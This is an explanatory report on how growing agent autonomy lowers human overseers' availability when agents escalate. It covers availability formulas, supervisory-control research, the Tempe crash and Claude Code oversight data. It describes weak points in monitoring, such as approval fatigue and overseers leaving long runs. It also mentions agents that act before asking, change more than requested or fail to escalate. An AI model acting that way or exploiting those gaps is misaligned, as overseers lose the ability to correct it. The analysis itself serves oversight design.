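# Why greater agent autonomy makes the overseer less available when the agent escalates

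## What it means for an overseer to be available

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and acts on other software by editing files, running commands and sending messages. People who deploy agents commonly reserve some decisions for a human. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, describe human oversight as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. That authority is of little use unless the person gives a good answer in time for it to matter. As agents grow more autonomous, they ask for help less often, and someone who hears from an agent once a week has less reason to stand by than someone who hears from it every ten minutes.

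For example, an engineer at an online shop might start a coding agent at 7 p.m. on an overnight job, moving the shop's order records from an old database to a new one. At 2 a.m. the agent finds that 3,000 old records do not fit the new format. Deleting them would let the job finish, but there is no other copy, and the engineer's settings forbid the agent from deleting anything irrecoverable without approval. The agent stops and messages the engineer, who is asleep. The shop opens at 6 a.m. and the final switch to the new database takes an hour, so an answer after 5 a.m. would be too late for that night's run.

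The engineer here is the overseer, the person with the authority to answer, correct or stop the agent. The message is an escalation, a request for a person to decide before the agent goes on. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also describes escalations that the agent doesn't start itself. These come from checkpoints that the designers fix in advance, and from reviews that an orchestrator (the software coordinating several agents) starts when it detects odd behaviour or mounting cost. Under a typical rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates when the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. The guide also describes asynchronous approval, in which the agent pauses, notifies someone by email or chat, and resumes once it has permission. The agent can escalate and pause in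 this way even when nobody is awake to respond.

The deadline is how long after an escalation an answer still helps, here three hours. The fallback is what the agent does if no answer comes by then; a sensible one would leave the shop running on the old database for another day. The escalation rate is the number of escalations per agent per hour of running time, here one in seven hours, or about 0.14. Even at this low rate, an engineer with forty such agents would be very busy, with nearly six requests an hour.

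*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found deployed agents that batch their requests hourly or overnight. Of 15 systems in its case studies that tolerated long processing times, seven involved human review with relaxed timing. If a response isn't due until tomorrow afternoon, an overseer who is asleep when the agent escalates can still answer in time.

### Supervisory control

Engineers have studied this arrangement since the 1960s as supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while a machine does the detailed work. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, began with the problem of an operator on Earth working a mechanical arm on the moon, who has to cope with signal delay and surroundings they cannot directly observe. They proposed a remote unit that makes limited decisions of its own under supervision from Earth.

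Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compared supervisory control to managing staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning from the result. They also observed that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything in the system at once, and so needs it to give an alert when something requires attention. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, sets out a sequence of stages, in the last of which one person supervises several processes.

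A coding agent fits this description quite well, except that its delay is harder to predict. An engineer can calculate the delay to the moon beforehand because it comes from distance, but the delay when an agent escalates at 2 a.m. depends on how the overseer has learned to arrange their night.

### A formula for availability

Availability, A for short, is the probability that an escalation gets a sound answer before its deadline. It is the product of two factors:

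A = P(notice time + time to regain context + decision time ≤ deadline) × P(the answer is right, given that it is in time)

Takeover time runs from the agent's request to the person's first effective action, and it has three parts. Notice time lasts until the person sees the request. The person then regains context by working out what the agent was doing and why it stopped. Decision time covers weighing the options and sending the answer.

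Suppose the engineer sleeps with the phone on and answers before five on six nights out of ten. Suppose also that seven in ten of those answers are right, because someone who has just woken and is reading a small screen may forget that the accounts department still needs the old records. Availability is then A = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. These figures are invented, but they show how much a louder alarm could help. If it raised the first factor to 0.9, A would rise to 0.63, but unless the answers also became more accurate, no alarm could raise A above 0.7.

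The formula for A has a precedent in nuclear safety. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) computes the overall probability of human error as 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). Pt is the probability of failure because the action takes longer than the time available. Pc is the probability of a cognitive failure, such as missing a cue, misunderstanding the situation or choosing wrongly. The chance of success is then (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), which has the same form as A. The NRC treats both the time available and the time required as uncertain. Agent designers would benefit from doing the same, since it is often unclear when an answer stops being useful.

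The second factor in A is conditional because an overseer can respond faster by reviewing less carefully. An engineer who approves every request from the lock screen in ten seconds meets every deadline without reading the requests. If 95 requests in 100 deserve approval, the engineer's decisions are still right 95% of the time, so the second factor is 0.95. Anyone estimating A should therefore estimate it separately for the requests that deserve refusal, where the same engineer scores zero.

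A person can be formally "in the loop", because the agent cannot proceed without approval, while the overseer's availability, A, is close to zero for the requests that approval exists to catch. Faas and colleagues, drawing on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, hold that an approval step provides no oversight when people approve requests as a matter of routine. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, which proposes a classification of agents. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A deployment counts as T3, whatever its settings, if its approval log shows that people consistently accept requests reflexively.

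A deadline alone can produce the same result. If the 2 a.m. request expires after ten minutes and the engineer answers in time on one night in fifty, A is 0.02 × 0.7, or 0.014. If the agent deletes the records and reports afterwards, the deadline has passed before it sends the message, so A is zero. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this last arrangement notification rather than control.

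### Away, busy, unprepared

An overseer may fail to give a sound answer because they are away, are busy with other work, or don't know enough. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless for another.

The sleeping engineer is away, which lengthens notice time. The remedies are an on-call rota, a colleague in another time zone, or a job designed to have a later deadline. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a simple model of absence. It divides time into periods, and in each period the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question. Under these assumptions, a lone question gets an answer within d periods with probability 1 − (1 − a)^d, which is 0.67 when a = 0.2 and d = 5.

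A busy overseer is present but occupied. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two coding agents that work for one person and have both stopped to ask a question. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The question that goes second needs two periods in which the person is available, so its chance of an answer within the same five periods drops to 0.26. Adding people, assigning fewer agents to each, answering in a better order, or reducing the number of questions would help here, but waking the person faster would not. Wang and colleagues also cite OpenTable's customer-service agents, which follow escalation rules with thresholds that can change when staffing is tight.

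An unprepared overseer is present and free but lacks the context or the skill to answer well. Regaining context takes longer and the answer is less likely to be right, which worsens both factors of A. Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* gives some idea of how much this matters compared with queueing. It used a simulation of unmanned aircraft to predict how many vehicles one operator could handle. Counting the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator cut the prediction by up to 67%, and the main source of delay was loss of situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what was going on). Even in a highly automated system that involved the operator only in exceptions, which should have reduced queueing, waiting due to lost awareness cut capacity by 36%. These percentages are predictions about aircraft and will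 not carry over to coding agents, but they suggest that much of the delay can remain even when the queue is empty.

One request can meet more than one of these obstacles. An engineer woken by the phone at 2 a.m. is no longer away, but is unprepared. A better alarm may then replace late answers with prompt but wrong ones, which are worse than no answer if the agent's fallback was safe. To be prepared, the overseer needs a request that explains the situation clearly and must have kept up the relevant skill.

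### Two strengths of the claim

The weak form of the claim that autonomy makes overseers less available is that they tend to be less available for each escalation as escalations become rarer. The strong form adds that total harm therefore rises.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for something close to the weak form. They argue that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events that demand familiarity and skill, which are the events where oversight matters most. Their position paper rests largely on earlier research into automation and on early studies of AI users, and it does not measure A at different escalation rates. It mostly concerns being unprepared, whereas the weak form also covers people who have gone to bed or taken on other work. Wang and colleagues'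 model treats a as constant however often the agents ask, but if the weak form is true, a falls when the questions become rare.

The qualification "tends to" is necessary because very frequent requests also lower availability. People read requests less carefully as they accumulate, which Mitchell and colleagues and others call approval fatigue. An overseer who goes from two hundred requests a day to twenty may well become more available. The weak form concerns reductions below that level.

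The strong form does not follow from the weak one. Let r be the escalation rate and L the average loss when an escalation gets no sound answer in time. The expected loss per hour from these failures is r × (1 − A) × L. Suppose an agent escalates once an hour and A is 0.9, which gives 0.1 failures an hour. A better agent escalates once every ten hours, but its overseer becomes less attentive and A falls to 0.42. There are now 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.058 failures an hour, so with L unchanged the expected loss has fallen even though availability has more than halved. If the better agent escalated once every five hours with the same A, failures would rise slightly, to 0.116 an hour. Since 1 − A cannot exceed 1, failures per escalation can grow at most tenfold when A starts at 0.9, so cutting the escalation rate by more than a factor of ten must reduce the number of failures per hour.

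L may not stay constant, however, because if the agent now settles the easy questions alone, those that still reach a person may be the harder ones. A good fallback, by contrast, makes the agent less dependent on the overseer. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that acts without approval inside firm limits, with a tested safe state to retreat to, may be safer than one that relies on an unreliable human, which counts against the strong form of the argument.

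The expression also omits the harm from decisions that the agent takes without asking, and that harm depends on why the rate fell. A more capable agent may ask less because it has fewer open questions, for example when it can find the right time zone in the company's records. The decisions it takes without asking then need not do more harm than before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using data on an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, which allows for this case.

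An automatic check may instead replace the person. The Singapore document recommends AI-assisted oversight among other methods, and Mitchell and colleagues favour automated pre-checks for properties that require no judgement. The number of open questions then stays the same, and the harm depends on what the check lets through.

Or the user may switch the requests off. An engineer who is tired of night-time messages can give the agent permission to delete anything that blocks its work. The decisions are as risky as before, but no person or program reviews them first. In a log that records only escalations, this looks the same as an improvement in the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is working on its own for longer, which any of these causes could produce.

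## Why people step back as agents ask less often

When a coding agent runs for hours without asking a question, the engineer overseeing it may go home, start more agents, or stay at the desk and gradually lose track of the job. If the agent then escalates, the engineer is away, busy, or unprepared. The claim that autonomy causes this rests partly on arithmetic, which holds if one accepts the inputs, and partly on conjecture about how people behave, which needs evidence.

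### The price of standing by

Staying ready to answer costs something, even if only an evening or the other work a person could have done. Let c be that cost per hour, R the total number of escalations per hour from all the agents a person oversees, and L, as before, the average loss per failed escalation. Suppose for now that a person who stands by always prevents the loss and a person who leaves never does. Standing by then saves R × L an hour on average, so it pays only if

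R × L > c

If standing by costs $60 an hour (c) and avoids a $40 loss per escalation (L), the break-even point is 1.5 escalations an hour. At three escalations an hour, standing by saves $120, which is more than it costs. At one every two hours, it saves only $20 an hour, so a sensible person leaves.

This overstates the benefit of standing by, because people who leave still answer some requests and people who stay get some wrong. The engineer who slept with the phone on had an availability of 0.42. If sitting at the desk would raise that to 0.9, the gain is 0.48 × L per escalation, and the break-even point rises to about 3.1 escalations an hour. The break-even point rises further if the person at the desk is less useful, for example because they have forgotten how the job works.

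When standing by costs less, fewer escalations are needed to justify it. Carrying a phone might cost $5 an hour, and if it worked as well as sitting at the desk, one escalation in eight hours would be enough. Fewer are also needed when L, the loss from an unanswered request, is large. At one escalation in a hundred hours, standing by at $60 an hour is worthwhile if an unanswered request costs more than $6,000, which is a lot for a coding job but not for a system that makes payments.

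The inequality is arithmetic, but the claim that people act on it is conjecture. Few people with a coding agent work out R × L, and the person who bears c often doesn't bear L, since the engineer loses the sleep while the shop loses the day. After some quiet weeks, the engineer may also come to think of R as zero even if it isn't. Not bearing L and underestimating R would both lead people to leave earlier than the shop would want.

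There is some evidence that people step away while agents work. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes users who tend to switch to other activities while an agent runs, or stay to watch and wonder whether they are wasting their time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) classifies the ways developers supervise coding agents. In one category, "wait", the developer leaves the agent working and steps away, switches task or works with another agent. One developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) gives the agent a task, goes to meetings and comes back to results. None of this evidence compares the same people at different escalation rates, so it cannot show that people leave because agents escalate less often.

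*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that other developers kept monitoring agents after handing over the work. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). An agent that has misunderstood its task may not escalate when it should, so these developers had a reason to watch that R leaves out. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) drew on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 respondents, all with at least three years' professional experience. These developers supervised their agents actively and gave them only a few tasks at a time. The paper offers these findings about work with 2025 agents as a baseline for later comparison.

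Many deployed agents also still need people too often for the question to arise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), citing *Measuring Agents in Production*, reports that 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. If ten steps take a few minutes, R is far above 1.5.

### More agents for the same person

Someone who stays at the desk has time to spare, and can use it to run more agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out how many robots one person could handle. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to set it going again. One robot therefore takes up IT ÷ (NT + IT) of the person's time, and fan-out, the number of robots the person can keep going, is the inverse:

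fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

With five minutes of interaction, a neglect time of 25 minutes allows six agents and one of 120 minutes allows 25. The shorter time is about the longest run that developers mentioned in the interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). If every period of neglect ends in an escalation, the overseer's hour looks like this:

| Neglect time | Agents | Escalations per agent per hour | Total per hour | Share of overseer's time |
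|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 min | 6 | 2 | 12 | 100% |
| 120 min | 25 | 0.48 | 12 | 100% |
| 120 min | 6 | 0.48 | 2.9 | 24% |
| 120 min | 3 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 12% |

The same improvement in agents can make an overseer either busy or absent, depending on how many agents they run. An overseer who goes from six agents to 25 as the agents improve gets as many requests as before, so they can't leave and have no spare time for an unexpected one. If they run only three of the improved agents, requests fall just below the break-even point of 1.5 an hour, and they have reason to go home.

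The formula gives an upper limit, and whether people reach it depends on how they behave. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) described using the time that autonomy frees to manage more robots as a current trend. The best evidence about coders comes from *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 14 people experienced in running several coding agents at once. They started more sessions because they were idle while waiting for an agent to finish. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions, and one who ran five or six was almost always answering an agent's questions or redirecting it. The interviewees also missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed input. Long and colleagues recruited them because they worked this way, so the interviews do not show how common the practice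 is.

Long and colleagues then gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. On short coding tasks, the developers finished 63% faster and supervised about one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful when they redirected an agent. They seem to have used some of the attention the dashboard saved to run another agent.

Three sessions is still far fewer than 25. One reason, according to Olsen and Goodrich, is that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has to pick which robot to help next and then regain context. They think these steps are probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robot is. People who don't trust a robot also intervene sooner, which shortens its neglect time. A long neglect time doesn't prove autonomy, because a slower robot can also go longer without attention.

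For this reason, it is risky to use interaction time measured with a stopwatch in the formula. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure fan-out and how long the robots stay active, then calculate interaction effort from those. If an engineer's agents run for 25 minutes but the engineer can keep only four going, the interaction effort is 25 ÷ 3, or about 8.3 minutes per agent, even if the typing takes five.

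Cummings and Mitchell (2008), whose simulation of unmanned aircraft came up earlier, corrected the formula for waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) covers the time a vehicle spends in a queue for the operator and the time it needs help before the operator notices. If agents wait five minutes on average, the fan-out of 25 in the example falls to 13. In the simulation, 12 people each supervised four aircraft in two half-hour sessions. An interaction took 82 seconds on average and a wait in the queue 35 seconds, but a need the operator hadn't noticed went unattended for 264 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell counted those 264 seconds only while the operator was doing nothing else, so operators with time to spare did not always use it to watch the aircraft.

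The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only three people at each level of automation. An agent that explicitly escalates would also avoid some of the unnoticed waiting, but it can escalate only the problems it detects.

### The requests that remain

Suppose an agent sends ten requests a day. Eight take two minutes each to answer, and two take 15. The overseer spends 46 minutes a day on them, or 4.6 minutes per request. A better agent settles the eight easy ones itself. The escalation rate falls by 80%, but the overseer still spends 30 minutes a day, and the average request now takes 15 minutes, more than three times as long as before.

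The two hard requests may also get harder to answer. Answering the eight easy ones kept the overseer up to date on the job, and without them the overseer has to work out what has happened since the job began. If each hard request then takes 23 minutes, the overseer is back to spending 46 minutes a day, and the better agent has saved them no time.

The averages follow from arithmetic, but they assume that the easy requests disappear first. An overconfident agent might also stop asking about hard cases. The remaining requests would then be no harder than before, and more of the hard decisions would go through without review. If the remaining requests are harder and this raises L from $40 to $200, the break-even point falls to 0.3 escalations an hour, which gives a sensible overseer more reason to stay.

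*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation makes the remaining work harder. It is about process plants, where automatic controls ran the normal operation and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers saw the operator as unreliable and tried to eliminate the role, but they left the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The job became an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, and designers often gave little thought to supporting it.

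Bainbridge argued that an operator who takes over a process needs to know its current state as well as how the plant works in general. Operators who control the process by hand know its state from their earlier predictions and decisions, and they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automatic control must act on minimal information until they have had time to check and think. Taking over also requires more skill than average, because something is usually wrong, but operators' skills fade when they don't use them.

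Watching the automation more closely isn't much of a remedy. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

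How far this carries over to AI agents depends largely on deadlines. Bainbridge found that people are impressive problem solvers, but less effective under time pressure. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies the argument to one person in charge of a fleet of agents, and concedes that office workers rarely have to respond within seconds, as plant operators do. But Friedrichsen expects employers to create time pressure by demanding that people check agents' work as fast as agents produce it. Agents often present plans of 50 or 100 lines, and a reviewer can easily miss the one bad step when most of the plan is fine.

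Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge to AI agents, and cite work in which developers had become distant from the code they were supposed to review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds machine speed as a second cause. If a system can patch a security flaw in seconds, an approval step is a bottleneck, and somebody will remove it. The paper concludes that people should be involved where they can do the job competently, since involving them everywhere would only make them more complacent.

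### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. In the driver's seat was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

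The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. On this trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving with her eyes down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming to her account throughout. In the three minutes before the impact she looked down 23 times, the last time from six seconds until about one second before it.

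The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because of concern about false alarms, Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second at that point, and it gave the operator no alert during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. No one could have responded in time, so availability for that alert was zero. The only protection left was for the operator to be watching the road already. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond.

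The operator was present throughout, but occupied with something else. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate measures against automation complacency as a contributing factor. Automation complacency is insufficient attention to an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The NTSB relied on earlier research for evidence of this general effect. One crash can't establish that the car's reliability caused her inattention, especially as supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars and a phone is distracting anywhere.

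Uber had also put two people in each car until about five months before the crash. One watched the road and the other made notes on a laptop. After a new tablet made note-taking easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which it said allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. A developer similarly uses saved time to run more machines when they start another agent in a quiet moment. The remaining operator's job now sometimes required looking away from the road to use the tablet.

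### Where the chain breaks

Fewer interruptions can make people more attentive. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which pilots reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, presumably because they didn't have to fly by hand. In abnormal environmental conditions they reported planning in less depth with it on, presumably because the autopilot was handling the conditions for them. In other experiments, people did better under manual control when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. So a lower escalation rate should help an overseer who previously had too much to do, if the attention it frees stays on the same job. One developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* spends the time saved on design decisions and validating solutions, which would keep the work fresh in mind. If the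 time goes to a different project or a television show, fewer requests still leave the overseer less prepared.

A duty officer is paid to wait, so they gain little by leaving even when requests are rare. The employer then has to decide whether requests are frequent enough to justify the officer's wage. With L still at $40, one agent that escalates every ten hours would never justify an officer at $60 an hour. Forty such agents together send four requests an hour, and answering them saves $160, so an employer that can pool agents can afford an officer. But an officer covering forty agents may know very little about any one agent's job.

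Paying someone to be on call also secures their presence more reliably than their attention. The Uber operator in the Tempe crash was on duty and had a rule against using a phone. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst kinds of job, very boring but very responsible, and knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. A duty officer is therefore most useful when the job is to answer a signal rather than watch for trouble, and when the employer doesn't assign the officer more agents to oversee during quiet hours.

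People may also take an alert more seriously because it is rare. The Tempe trip offers some support for this. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that its driving system was disengaging, and the operator took manual control three seconds later. Although she often wasn't paying attention to the road during that trip, she could still respond to a clear signal. Frequent requests cause approval fatigue, and Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators.

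Making alerts rarer helps only if they arrive early enough, are usually genuine, and can be acted on without much context. A driver needs almost no context to take the wheel. The 2 a.m. message about the old records is genuine and arrives early enough, but the engineer who reads it still has to remember who needs those records and why.

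## Measuring whether people are there for deployed agents

### What to log

A team can estimate availability only if it records every escalation, including those that nobody answers. For each one, the log should include when the agent sent it, when the overseer opened it, when and how the overseer answered, and the deadline. The time between sending and opening is the notice time. The time between opening and answering covers regaining context and deciding, which are hard for an outside observer to tell apart.

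If the team also records running time and who oversees which agent, it can calculate the escalation rate, the distribution of response times, the share of answers that arrive before the deadline, and the number of agents each person oversees. It should break each of these down by hour of day.

It needs the full distribution because a mean can mislead. Here are two invented teams that each received ten requests:

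| Response times | Mean | Within 30 minutes | Within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in 2 minutes, one in 9 hours | 56 min | 90% | 90% |
| All ten in 56 minutes | 56 min | 0% | 100% |

The teams have the same mean response time, but which one is more available depends on the deadline. An unanswered request also has no response time. If the team with nine quick answers had never answered the tenth request, and its log left that request out, its mean would fall to two minutes.

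Response times in software projects are about as uneven. Agents usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that the project accepts ("merges") or rejects. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the agents' accepted pull requests were merged within six minutes, but the median was 2.2 hours for accepted pull requests that drew a review or comment. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers all accepted pull requests, from people as well as agents, in two large projects. In one, vLLM, the recent median was about a day, but the slowest tenth took 16.8 days or more.

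The share of answers that arrive before the deadline directly estimates the first factor of A, if someone has set a deadline. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 17% of deployments had no defined limit yet on how long the agent could take from start to finish. Without such a limit, a team will struggle to tell when an answer is late.

The number of agents per person and the hour of day help show why answers are late. People are away if late answers cluster at 2 a.m., and busy if they cluster when several agents are waiting for the same person. Prompt but wrong answers suggest that people are unprepared.

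The log should also record whether a person gave the answer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58% of reviewed agent pull requests were reviewed only by other agents, and 8% only by humans. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the average project merges 34.5% of its agents' pull requests without human review, not much more than the 30.5% for pull requests that people wrote. An approval on file is therefore weak evidence that a person was there.

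### How long Claude Code runs alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured some of this on a large scale. Its main unit is the turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

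Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the increase came from a very small share of turns. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause, and that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff data looks more like the benign case, in which people step in less because the agent needs less help.

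The study also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval, approving no actions manually, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls (single actions, such as running a command). Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex as having some human involvement. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved, so both figures are upper bounds. Involvement is also a loose standard, since it may include a person who wrote the original instructions and then stopped monitoring the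 agent.

These figures measure how long agents run before they stop, but not how long they then wait for somebody to respond.

### Whether experienced users still watch

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approvals and interruptions as a sign that experienced users no longer approve every step, but monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong. An interruption is good evidence that somebody was there. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A person would usually have to be following the work to notice either problem.

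This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study counts interruptions per turn, and a longer turn leaves more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long as beginners', a rise from 5% to 9% would mean they interrupted no more often per minute than beginners did. The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication had averaged about five a day. These people may have been more attentive from the start or had harder tasks that needed more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

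More importantly, half of all turns end within 45 seconds, before the user has had much chance to leave. An interruption rate over all turns is therefore very weak evidence about the 45-minute turns, when the user is likely to be away. Testing Anthropic's reading would require interruption rates for turns of different lengths, preferably measured per minute.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* comes closer to this. Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, used its customers' Claude Code telemetry to calculate the share of each turn in which a human was actively involved. This share was 30% or less in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length and in 83% of turns above the 99.9th. This suggests that people mostly leave long turns alone, but part of the gap follows from the definition, because a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn and about 1% of a 90-minute one. The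 measure would also miss someone who watches the screen for an hour without typing.

Independent evidence is mixed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. They also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that it had failed. They pushed back about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code, so these developers evidently checked its work.

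But pushback comes after the turn has ended, possibly the next morning, so it shows that people review the work, not that they are available while the agent runs. Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked more often. If the lower rate is typical, oversight depends a good deal on people noticing problems for themselves. The sample is narrow, with about 16% of sessions coming from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

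Anthropic's reading is plausible for short turns, when somebody is at the keyboard. It remains untested for long turns, and examples that Anthropic later published suggest otherwise. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. The engineer also started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning.

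### Approval fatigue

Someone can also be at the keyboard and answer every request without much thought. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, and they approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate isn't a fault in itself. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to say no when a request looked like a real decision.

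Many users had stopped answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Smaller studies help explain why. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing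 a short command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

The most direct measurement comes from a trial that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor ran it with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The vendor's researchers could then compare each tester's decision with that of auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, on the same command.

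The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked it 937 times, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements, from which the other cells follow:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. On these numbers, a person who reviews every command adds very little to a good automatic check.

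All of these testers were present and answered the prompt, so the first factor of A was close to one. The second factor was 0.136 for the requests that should have been refused.

Early in a session, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would predict this decline, but it explains a fairly small part of the failure, since people missed about 83% even when they had seen few prompts. Showing fewer prompts per session might therefore bring the rate back up to 17%, but these results give no reason to expect it to reach 90%. The testers may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts, or found these ones hard to read.

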